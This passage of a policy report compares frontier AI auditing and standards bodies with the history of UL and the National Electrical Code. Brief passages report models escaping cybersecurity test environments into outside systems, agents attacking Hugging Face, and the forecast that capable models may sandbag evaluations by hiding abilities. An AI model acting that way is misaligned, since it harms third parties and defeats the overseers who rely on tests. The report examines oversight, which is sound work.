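| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial access to the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; records of past incidents; interviews in several departments | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
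| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data; automatic monitoring; the right to examine any decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records; physical tests of chips; unannounced inspections; several independent audit teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

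If a developer claimed that its models could not do much to help a hacker, AAL-1 auditors would spend a few weeks trying to get such help from one model and report whether they succeeded. At AAL-2, they would also repeat some of the company's tests, to see whether it had picked out the favorable results, and check that managers had followed the rules for approving a release. Auditors at both levels assume that the company is not trying to deceive them. AAL-3 auditors would account for the company's computing power to make sure that it had not secretly trained another, more dangerous model. AAL-4 is for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where even a party determined to cheat must not succeed.

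AAL-1 is much like testing a sample that the manufacturer sends in, which Merrill thought was a fallacious way to judge a factory's output. In one AAL-2 check, auditors build a statistical signature of the model they tested and compare it with the model the public is using. This is closer to the UL label service's practice of buying labelled goods in shops.

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be practical by mid-2026 if companies invested in it, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might follow in 2027. They call their cost figures very uncertain, but money is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. Trained auditors and secure ways to give them access are probably scarcer. Some contributors work for organisations that would conduct audits or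 certify the results, including METR, UL Solutions and AIUC, so they have an interest in demand for audits. The levels are still useful because they require auditors to state what an audit could not have found.

### Who can test a model before release

The US government has the widest access of any tester described so far. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026), CAISI can test their models before and after release, and the developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed. Testing these versions shows the worst that could happen if the safeguards failed. CAISI can also run tests in classified settings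 and bring in experts from other agencies. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

These tests can prevent harm. Brundage and colleagues report that CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, found safety problems in earlier models, which the developers then fixed before release. But the agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot make a developer fix the problems it finds. A developer that passes also receives no certificate to show its customers.

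On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government access to their most advanced models 30 days before release. Officials are meant to use the time to find and address cybersecurity threats, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026). Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier outline had asked for 90 days and that the administration abandoned a stricter version after companies complained. Thirty days is roughly the length of a short AAL-1 audit, while 90 would have left time for a small AAL-2 audit. The order also forbids federal agencies to require a licence or approval before release, so a company can ignore a bad result.

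The order mostly anticipates harm. Defense One links the administration's change of approach to the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws, rather than to an attack using it. UL learned about the dangers of acetylene from explosions, whereas a demonstration of a model's abilities was enough to prompt the government to act.

The government's method for choosing which models to test is secret. The order told agencies to build classified benchmarks, which the National Security Agency would use to determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials finished the wider framework for voluntary reviews by the 1 August deadline. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before a White House briefing, and that the White House would not say whether it planned to publish the framework. Unless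 it is published, any company left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to take part without having read it.

On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than 25 other organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left, asked the president to release the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that a process known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see the framework while writing its own rules. They also warned that early access to a model brings the power to keep it from the public. That seems doubtful, given the order's ban on licensing, but outsiders can't be sure without seeing the framework's text.

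There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, since a developer could train a model to pass them. That reason does not apply to the rules on who must be tested, how long testing lasts and what happens afterwards. UL gave each manufacturer a copy of the handbook that the factory inspector used, which made inspections fairer without making them easier to cheat. Private laboratories also cannot certify systems against requirements they have never seen.

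### State laws and the White House accord

Several states have begun to turn voluntary assessment into a legal duty. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets frontier developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, which government bodies can then check. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, presents this as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to detailed rules. The report also concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models; without it, the state would have too few people to check what developers disclose.

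Illinois has gone further with SB 315, now law, which requires frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition is an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California bills.

California's two newer laws, signed in September 2026, deal with the auditors themselves. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups on standards and procedures for independent verification organizations. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agency must certify such organizations by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. Together the laws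 amount to a system of accreditation, which UL never had in its early decades, when its authority came from the insurers who relied on it.

The timetable is slow compared with the pace of AI progress. If the length of task that an agent can complete alone keeps doubling at the rate Trout and colleagues report, it will grow sixteenfold between September 2026 and January 2028. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system for verification organisations, and the recommendation could lead to a bill in 2027.

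The coalition points out that state lawmakers had started work on the audit laws before news broke that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. To that extent, the states were anticipating incidents, while the federal government has acted more in response to them.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developers intend. An internal team and then an independent external auditor or evaluator check that the controls work, and an independent committee of the board receives the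 reports. The controls must also keep models from hacking into other systems, a requirement Mascellino connects to a run of incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models got out of their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg defended the accord as a start. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the text allows for the possibility that lawmakers may later write the same steps into law, which is consistent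 with his view.

In December the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The order of the dates is also awkward, because each company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled its own standards for the auditor to measure it against.

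The accord also does not say who is fit to be an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, an article in Fortune, objects that it does not define the qualifications or independence an assessor needs and has no rule on conflicts of interest. A developer could hire a firm that had helped to design the controls, give it a narrow task, publish the favourable result, and still have kept the same promise as a developer that paid for a thorough investigation. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules on who may audit would help her business, but the gap she describes is hard to dispute.

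New York's 1881 rules were just as vague about how to approve insulation, but the underwriters' own surveyors checked it, and the underwriters' members would pay for a mistake. Under the accord, the company chooses and pays the auditor. Even METR, which charges no ordinary audit fee, depended on free computing credits from OpenAI when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors at AAL-3 to be paid by someone other than the company they audit. California's register could at least exclude unqualified firms, if the state sets demanding entry conditions.

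### Where the comparison with product testing breaks down

UL could rely on samples because a factory kept making the same switch. AI developers have one advantage over factories, which is that every copy of a model's weights is identical, so careless work can't introduce defects into some copies. But the developer can change the model, its instructions, its filters or the tools it can use at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and that companies often update their systems without having outside testers check them again.

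Quarterly retesting is one way to keep up with changes to AI systems. Desai praises a joint offering from AIUC and the American accountants' institute that combines a conventional audit of controls with AIUC-1's quarterly tests. This is clearly better than a yearly certificate, but if a developer makes a significant change every two weeks and the testers return every 13 weeks, the latest test describes the system in use only about 15 per cent of the time. An evaluation that takes three weeks could be out of date before the testers finish it.

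UL dealt with the problem by forbidding manufacturers to change an approved design without consulting it. An AI certificate could carry the same condition, but developers would have to wait for a tester before each important update, including those that fix security flaws. Brundage and colleagues prefer to check more often the things that change faster. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, and again after a major release or a serious incident, while software monitored the live system continuously. At AAL-3, a certificate would automatically become invalid after a material change. Continuous monitoring can quickly show that a system has changed, but someone still has to determine whether the change made it more dangerous.

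It also requires lasting access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets, and each auditor with that access adds to the risk of a leak. One solution is a sealed computing environment in which the auditor cannot copy the model and the developer cannot see the tests. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but so far only on small systems that the public does not use.

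A safety test needs a pass threshold. To pass UL's test, a switch had to remain serviceable after 6,000 operations. For AI, the acceptable failure rate depends on the harm a failure would cause. A filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 harmful requests might be good enough for insults but inadequate for instructions on making a biological weapon. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) reports that assessors do not yet agree even on which risks matter most, and that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that measure what their designers intend.

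For now, auditors can measure a developer against the law, industry practice and its own safety framework. The framework is often the most specific of the three, so a company with lax limits could pass an audit that a stricter company would fail. Vague wording in a verdict can also hide the lack of a threshold. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes a sample conclusion that auditors found no evidence that a system could "reliably assist" with new kinds of cyberattack. Two competent auditors could see the same results and disagree about whether help that worked one time in five was reliable.

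A toaster cannot detect that it is being tested, but an AI model might learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Volkswagen's diesel cars also behaved differently under test, because their software cut emissions whenever it detected an official inspection. But engineers had written that software on purpose, and an investigator could find it. Brundage and colleagues forecast that more capable AI systems will be more likely to underperform strategically, which evaluators call sandbagging. A model that did this would pass a capability evaluation because it was capable enough to hide its dangerous abilities.

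The break-ins that preceded the accord show that a model's beliefs about its surroundings can make it look worse in a test as well as better. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models, during cybersecurity evaluations, reached the internet and got into other organisations' systems. In its September 2026 review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic explained that the models' instructions described a simulation, and that the models discounted evidence that the systems around them were real. It found no attempt at concealment. The models might have been less reckless if they had known that the targets were real.

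The main way to detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during tests, is to examine the model's internals instead of relying on its answers. AAL-2 auditors would do this, and could also compare the model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use. Black-box testers can do little of either. No one knows how well the internal methods would work against a model that was good at hiding its abilities, so finding no sandbagging should count for less as models become more capable.

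UL's engineers were good at imagining misuse, such as someone putting marbles in a hand dryer. Their task was manageable because a product like a hand dryer does only one thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it is difficult to predict how people will use or misuse an AI system in different settings. Red-teamers can search creatively for failures, much as security consultants do when a company hires them to break into its network, but they cannot try every combination of request, tool and user.

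A system built from safe parts can also be unsafe. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still cause harm once a customer connects it to email, a payment system and other agents. Electricians had to follow the National Electrical Code when installing even an approved switch, and an inspector checked the result. UL 3115 and AIUC-1 partly serve this purpose for particular products and agents. Most businesses that connect a frontier model to their own systems have no equivalent of the building inspector.

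Testing AI systems can cause harm outside the laboratory, a risk UL largely avoided because its test fires stayed inside. An evaluation of hacking ability needs realistic targets and a capable model, often with its safeguards turned off. In 2026, such tests at several leading developers reached outside companies. Stronger containment would reduce the danger, but isolating the model from real systems also makes the test less like the conditions in which people will use it.

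## How the National Electrical Code was agreed, revised and made law

An electrician wiring a British house in the 1890s had to know both the electricity supplier's rules and the householder's insurer's rules. According to the IET, at least 26 sets of rules existed by 1899. American contractors faced fewer, perhaps even fewer than the five conflicting codes usually counted for 1895. Delegates to the National Conference on Standard Electrical Rules in March 1896 received five sets of rules, but two were British. The three American codes belonged to the National Board of Fire Underwriters, the factory mutuals and the National Electric Light Association, which represented electric light companies.

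These three codes came from one earlier text, so they differed more in their numbers than in their principles. For a 0000 wire, the thickest standard gauge, the National Board allowed 218 amperes and the other two allowed 175. Work that passed under one code could therefore fail under another, and a rule change could leave a company with stock it could no longer use.

### The bureau that met once

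The earlier text came from a first attempt at agreement in August 1890, when the light companies' association met the insurers in Cape May. Fourteen insurance organisations, representing a hundred or more companies, attended along with the main electrical manufacturers. They founded a National Electric Insurance Bureau to align their interests, and a committee of five drafted a code that insurance boards across the country generally accepted.

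The bureau's president, an insurance man, never called another meeting. For the next few years, insurers amended the rules without the electrical companies. William McDevitt of the Philadelphia underwriters recalled suggesting, at the first meeting of a new inspectors' association, that the light companies should take part. Some other inspectors opposed the idea.

The delegates of 1896 did not want this to happen again. They spent much of their two-day meeting on membership and by-laws, and William Brophy, of Boston's wire department, warned them against going home with nobody authorised to reconvene them. Before they left, they were planning a second meeting for June.

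### Who came in 1896 and what they wanted

Twenty-two men attended. Their aims overlapped enough to make a single code possible, but they wanted it for different reasons:

| Interest | Speaker | What he wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Fire insurers | William Merrill, National Board | Rules that gave inspectors as few duties as possible, and no great changes to the Board's code |
| Electric light companies | C. H. Wilmerding | Rules that lasted, and a permanent body to revise them |
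| Architects | Alfred Stone | Cheaper wiring that did not depend on patented products |
| Manufacturers | Charles Scott, Westinghouse | Explicit, demanding specifications that kept out inferior goods without making electricity too expensive |
| Telegraph companies | Francis Jones | Freedom from rules meant for lighting circuits |
| Street railways | Frank Ford | Permission to light their own buildings from the trolley supply |
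| City inspectors | Morris Mead, Pittsburgh | Rules that a city could enforce by law |

Stone asked whether companies that sold electrical goods should help decide which goods were acceptable. "The moral force of what we do depends on whom we represent," he told the meeting. A committee recommended letting manufacturers speak but not vote on rules. Stone said the idea's strongest supporter on the committee came from a company that sold electrical appliances. This was probably S. Dana Greene of General Electric, who may have thought that a code would carry little weight if people suspected his company of writing it. The conference revised the committee's report before adopting it, but the bar on voting seems to have survived, since none of the nine bodies that recommended the Code in 1897 was a manufacturer.

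### Wires, pipes and fuses

The longest technical arguments were about margins of safety and who would pay for them. A. E. Kennelly, a consulting engineer who had measured how wires heat up, considered a wire safe if a person could keep a hand closed around it, which is possible up to about 122°F. In a room at 86°F, the wire's temperature could therefore rise by 36°F.

All the codes allowed less heating than Kennelly's limit. At full load, the light companies and the factory mutuals allowed a temperature rise of about 18°F, the National Board about 25°F and the British Board of Trade 30°F. Heating increases roughly with the square of the current, so a wire that warmed by 18°F at full load could carry about 40 per cent more current before it reached Kennelly's limit.

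Greene said that customers did not want to pay for more copper than they needed. But Boston's Edison company had written to another delegate that its customers nearly always added lamps later, and that they blamed the company for poor service if the wires were too thin. E. V. French of the factory mutuals had tested a wire at 20 amperes above the National Board's limit for open wiring, and its insulation began to soften in about ten minutes.

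By Merrill's account, the Board's limits on current were anticipatory rules. The Board wanted builders to group fuses in one place instead of adding one wherever a lamp cord joined the wiring, which was practical only if a No. 14 wire could carry 12 amperes rather than 10. The Board's engineers plotted Kennelly's figures as curves, straightened them, added a percentage and then ran experiments to check that the results were safe. The 1897 Code kept 12 amperes as the limit for rubber-covered No. 14 wire. For rubber-covered 0000 wire, the National Board of Fire Underwriters edition allowed 210 amperes, much closer to the insurers' old figure than to the 175 amperes in the other two codes.

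The delegates also argued about conduit, the pipe that protects wires inside a building. Stone complained that the rules tied architects to two or three patented products with an insulating lining, and that the cost put people off electricity. He and Brophy preferred plain iron pipe. Merrill said he was undecided, but he worried that rough edges inside the pipe would cut the wire's covering. His records showed more burn-outs from current escaping into metalwork than from any other cause. Francis Crocker, who represented the electrical engineers, thought that plain pipe would probably succeed but that only long experience could settle the question.

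Few delegates defended fuses. McDevitt said that even the best could sometimes carry 75 to 175 per cent more than their rated current without melting. Some delegates wanted a special committee to study the problem. Kennelly thought the rule should specify how much excess current must melt a fuse and how quickly, and that good manufacturers would then produce one. He was proposing a performance standard that could be set before any product could meet it. Brophy cited underground cables as a precedent. A few years earlier nobody could cover a cable satisfactorily with lead, but manufacturers had learned to do it once there was a demand.

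### How much accidents mattered

James Ayer of the light companies' association said the reason for wanting a national code was that existing rules conflicted. The delegates discussed accidents later, as they went through the clauses. Brophy described two deaths near Boston, which he blamed mainly on loose strands of lamp cord touching the metal socket while a 2,000-volt current was leaking. He also mentioned two fatal accidents caused by badly insulated transformers in Boston and nearby Winchester. These may have been the same two deaths.

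The text of the Code reflects some of this experience. Merrill told the conference that fires had started in the spaces behind switchboards, where people left rubbish and oily waste. The 1897 edition advises leaving a gap of at least ten or twelve inches between a switchboard and the floor, partly to avoid a half-hidden space where people would store such things.

But a known danger did not always lead to a rule. Brophy objected to bare bus bars, the metal bars that distribute a power station's current, because touching one on a high-voltage circuit could kill a person. Other delegates replied that covering the bars would obstruct cooling and make connections difficult. Merrill added that 80 per cent of the country's plants had uncovered bars and would be hard to change. The 1897 Code still permitted bare metal. By 1896 existing equipment had become an obstacle to a safer rule, which it had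 hardly been for the New York underwriters in 1881.

### From one agreement to regular revision

The conference asked a committee of seven to merge the codes. Three members came from insurance organisations, and the others represented architects, electrical engineers, street railways and light companies. The delegates also planned to send several hundred copies of the existing rules to manufacturers for criticism, so that companies without a vote could still point out mistakes.

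In 1897 the delegates of nine associations voted unanimously to recommend the new Code. Each association still had to approve it, because the delegates could not commit their organisations. Architects and engineers had helped to write the Code, but its title page presented it as the rules of the National Board of Fire Underwriters, whose members could refuse to insure a building.

British engineers had much more trouble getting insurers to accept their rules. They published the rules in 1882, but insurers did not recognise the engineers' authority, and an attempt to win them over before the 1897 edition had little success. It was 1916 before more than 50 insurers had adopted the rules. The Americans probably did better because their insurers had helped to write the text. They also had fewer differences to reconcile, since by Merrill's account nearly every underwriters' organisation outside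 New York City already used the National Board's code.

After the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA) took over the Code in 1911, revision became routine. According to NEMA, the electrical manufacturers' trade association, a committee of 31 held a public hearing and its own meetings on the 1920 edition over three days in March, and reported to the NFPA's members in May. This was the thirteenth edition in 23 years, or roughly one every two years. It contained 99 rules and had more requirements for electric organs than for hazardous locations, so the number of requirements on a subject was a poor guide to its danger.

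Dana Pierce, who chaired that committee, became president of Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1923. A. R. Small, also of UL, chaired the committee that produced the 1937 edition. This overlap probably helped keep the wiring rules and the product tests consistent, but it also gave one laboratory strong influence over both.

Small's committee had to revise a Code that had become hard to use. It put the general rules in the first chapters and the exceptions for special buildings, equipment and conditions in later ones, to avoid repetition (Johnston, 2020, *Origin Story*). At that time one committee handled the whole Code. It later divided the work by subject among code-making panels, and a correlating committee now checks that the panels' rules fit together. The association publishes the proposals in numbered reports, so anyone can look up how a rule came to change.

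A new edition now appears every three years. A proposal goes first to the panel responsible for the subject. In the 1980s the panel's decision then went to the association's annual meeting, where the members present could reject it. *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*, from a 1986 appeal, lists the groups that served on the panels: manufacturers, the electrical workers' union, contractors, utilities, testing laboratories, and users such as builders and hospitals. A mixed panel makes it harder for a manufacturer to get a rule that favours its product, because the manufacturer has to persuade the people who would install and pay for the product.

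Consulting so many groups takes time. A company that proposed a change in 1978 was aiming for the 1981 edition, and if the proposal failed, the next regular edition was due in 1984. This pace suited conduit and switches, which changed slowly, but was less suited to new hazards. A hazard discovered just after an edition appeared could go unaddressed for up to three years, or longer if the panel missed it in the next revision.

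### How a private text became law

Mead, the Pittsburgh official, did not want a code that relied on polite requests ("Please, will you"). His city had set up an inspection bureau by ordinance and printed the underwriters' rules in the same manual as the laws that gave the bureau its powers. Massachusetts required every city to appoint an inspector of wires.

Public inspectors could deal with people the insurers could not easily reach. Brophy said he had no difficulty with established firms in Boston, only with men who did cheap, bad work without telling the insurers or the city. A city could prosecute such a man even if the building's owner did not care about insurance, but an inspector had to find the work first. Merrill admitted that people in many parts of the country broke every clause of the existing rules every day.

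Inspectors also had to know which products to accept. The National Board's rules had listed approved wires by manufacturer, but Stone persuaded the conference to remove the list, arguing that a maker could win approval and then let the quality of its wire fall. Merrill explained that inspectors relied on such lists because a man in Racine, Wisconsin, for example, had no way of testing the wire in his stock. One specification required insulation to keep a certain resistance after two weeks under water.

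The 1897 Code did not favour particular wires but repeatedly called for "approved" materials and devices. In some cases, such as the protective case around a motor, it left the decision to the local inspection department. Inspectors could later consult UL's published lists when deciding what to approve. A city that adopted the Code therefore also gave practical force to the judgment of UL, a private laboratory. Laboratories, in turn, came to use the Code as a basis for labelling products.

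Many states and cities now adopt the Code by reference, which means their law names it instead of reprinting it. This saves legislators from writing nearly 900 pages of technical rules, but inspectors may keep enforcing an old edition until their state or city adopts the new one.

### How steel companies packed a meeting

Once governments adopted the Code almost automatically, a company could gain a great deal by controlling its contents. In 1978 Carlon, a manufacturer owned by Indian Head, asked the association to permit a flexible plastic conduit that competed with steel. The responsible panel approved the proposal in December 1979. It then needed only a simple majority of members attending the 1980 annual meeting.

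Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest American producer of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against plastic conduit. Allied paid the membership fees and expenses of 155 people, including its own employees and sales agents. The steel companies recruited 230 people in all, according to a case summary, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc*. The proposal lost by four votes, so if all 155 of Allied's recruits voted against it, their votes changed the result.

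One safety argument against plastic conduit was that it might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire, but the panel had approved it anyway. The Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission noted that a company generally does not break antitrust law by giving a standards body accurate technical information about a rival's product. Allied could have made its case at the meeting without paying for people to attend.

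Carlon sued in 1981. The jury found that the steel companies had "subverted" the association's consensus process and awarded $3.8 million, which antitrust law would triple. But the trial judge threw out the verdict. American law protects companies that jointly lobby a government, even for a law that would hurt their competitors, and he thought the association was so much like a legislature that the same protection should apply.

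The appeals court disagreed, and so did seven of the nine Supreme Court justices in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). They held that a private association is not a legislature just because legislatures routinely adopt its code. Its members include competitors with a financial interest in the result, and its standards affect the market even where they are not law, since insurers, inspectors and distributors also rely on them. Allied had broken none of the association's rules, but the Court did not accept this as a defence. A standards body needs safeguards that stop members with a financial interest from biasing its decisions, and rules without such safeguards do not excuse those members' conduct.

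The ruling gave companies a reason not to buy votes, but it came eight years after the meeting and protected competition rather than safety. A company whose product was kept out of the Code could sue over lost sales, while the people at risk from a weak rule might not know there had been a vote.

The association's safeguard, a panel of mixed interests, did not protect the final vote, which was open to anyone who had paid to join and attended. Under the arrangement of 1896 and 1897, manufacturers apparently had no vote and the other interests acted through delegates from their associations, so Allied would have gained nothing by enrolling 155 people. That arrangement also had a drawback, because it denied a vote to the companies that knew most about the products.

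## Who writes AI safety standards, and how fast

AI has no equivalent of the committee that writes the National Electrical Code for wiring. International and European standards bodies, an American government institute and the largest AI developers all write rules of some kind, and bills in Congress would decide by law who should write them. The formal bodies have the most settled procedures, but they have worked slowly. The European Union postponed part of its AI law partly because their standards were not ready.

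### The international and European committees

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), write AI standards through a joint committee, SC 42, whose members are national standards bodies. The committee's management-system standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. ISO estimates that a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, as long as one revision cycle of the Code. ISO's standards are voluntary, so their force depends on customers asking for them and governments adopting them.

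The EU's AI Act backs the work of the European AI standards committee, JTC 21. CEN and CENELEC, two federations of national standards bodies, jointly set up the committee in June 2021, the year the European Commission proposed the Act. The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, says that hundreds of experts from 35 countries take part and that nobody in the standards community has seen a larger committee structure.

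The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, and leaves the technical detail to "harmonised standards". The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, CEN and CENELEC write it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the standard passes, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows it then gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities treat the company as complying with the law. A company can comply in another way, but it has to show that it has done so.

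American cities and states also use private standards in their laws, but they adopt a code that already exists. The AI Act set compliance dates for companies before anyone had finished the standards for how to comply. ISO/IEC 42001 was not a ready substitute because it covers how an organisation manages AI to meet its own objectives, while the Act is meant to protect other people's health, safety and rights.

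### How late standards delayed a law

The main dates come from the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI by April 2025 |
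| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the deadline |
| June 2025 | The Commission extends the deadline to August 2025 |
| August 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss it again |
| 12 July 2026 | They adopt the first standard, EN 18286, on quality management |
| 27 July 2026 | The amending law takes effect and postpones the high-risk rules |
| 14 October 2026 | EN 18286 gains legal effect |
| 2 December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring (originally 2 August 2026) |
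| 2 August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

The August 2025 deadline was unrealistic when the Commission set it. In April, CEN and CENELEC said that the standards would not be ready until 2026 (Euronews, 2025). EN 18286 gained legal effect 41 months after the original request.

The amending law took effect six days before the first high-risk rules were due to apply. It delayed the high-risk rules by 16 months for the listed uses and by a year for AI in regulated products. Its preamble cites late standards, missing guidance and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons, so JTC 21 was not responsible for the whole delay.

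Postponement also increases the number of systems that escape the rules. A provider that puts a high-risk system on the market before the rules apply can keep selling it without new obligations unless it significantly changes the design. In 1896, people argued against a safer electrical rule because most power stations already had bare metal installed, and each month of delay similarly adds to the AI systems already in place. But AI developers change their products far more often than power stations replaced their switchboards, so their exemptions are less likely to last.

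The remaining standards may miss the new deadlines too. A list from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, shows those on risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity still in development in 2026. According to CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, several are expected only by April 2027. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, a standard adopted in April 2027 would take effect in July, leaving companies about five months to adjust before the December deadline. The Commission has been drafting fallback guidelines in case the standards are not ready.

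### What Europe gave up for speed

A committee of hundreds needs time to agree, so in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC cut steps to save time. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes the changes. If national members approve a draft at the public enquiry stage, it can be published without the usual formal vote. Small groups of experts already active in the committee finish the drafts. CEN and CENELEC had also postponed all new AI projects that the Commission had not requested until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete.

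CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls skipping the vote an "exceptional and temporary measure". It says that without a vote, the committee will address comments from the enquiry in the next version of the standard. Companies might therefore have to use a published standard with a fault someone has already pointed out. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned the fast track could undermine consensus.

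Without a final vote, companies have one less opportunity to pack a meeting with supporters, as Allied Tube did in 1980. But a few companies can more easily dominate a small drafting group. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, had already complained to the Ombudsman that large companies dominated AI standard-setting, and it wanted the experts' affiliations made public. The Commission told the Observatory that it held no documents showing them. It told the Ombudsman that standardisation was a private activity and that its seven officials in JTC 21 were observers and did not draft standards.

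On 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Her request seems modest compared with the record of the 1896 wiring conference, which showed which interest each speaker represented. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether a requirement is weak because of a technical difficulty or because a company preferred it that way.

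None of these standards is specifically for frontier models. By October 2026, Europe's formal standards system had produced one standard for high-risk systems. It had produced none for general-purpose models, because the Commission had not requested any.

### The American institute

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cannot make AI developers follow a standard. Its main contribution is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, a voluntary guide that divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. It helps a company organise its work but does not set a level of risk at which the company must stop.

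NIST also tries to help private committees start sooner. In 2025 it began piloting "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with public comments and then offers to standards bodies. The delegates of 1896 had a similar advantage because their three American codes had a common ancestor. A zero draft can shorten the early stages, but the committee still has to reach agreement, which took much of the time in Europe. In February 2026 NIST's testing centre, CAISI, also launched an initiative on standards for AI agents.

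### The developers' plan for their own authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum publishes reports on safety practices and helps its members share information about threats. It does not certify models or penalise members.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the testing would need expensive computing power and highly paid staff. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that his model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic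 and Google. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had been in talks before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on 12 September for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing.

Later that month the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) lists three intended tasks: standards for testing models before release, standards for reporting safety incidents, and certification of outside auditors. Certifying auditors would help fill a gap in the White House accord, which requires an external auditor but sets no qualifications for one. The organisers had considered several candidates for chief executive and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The authority had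 not started when these reports appeared, and in early December it still had time to meet that target.

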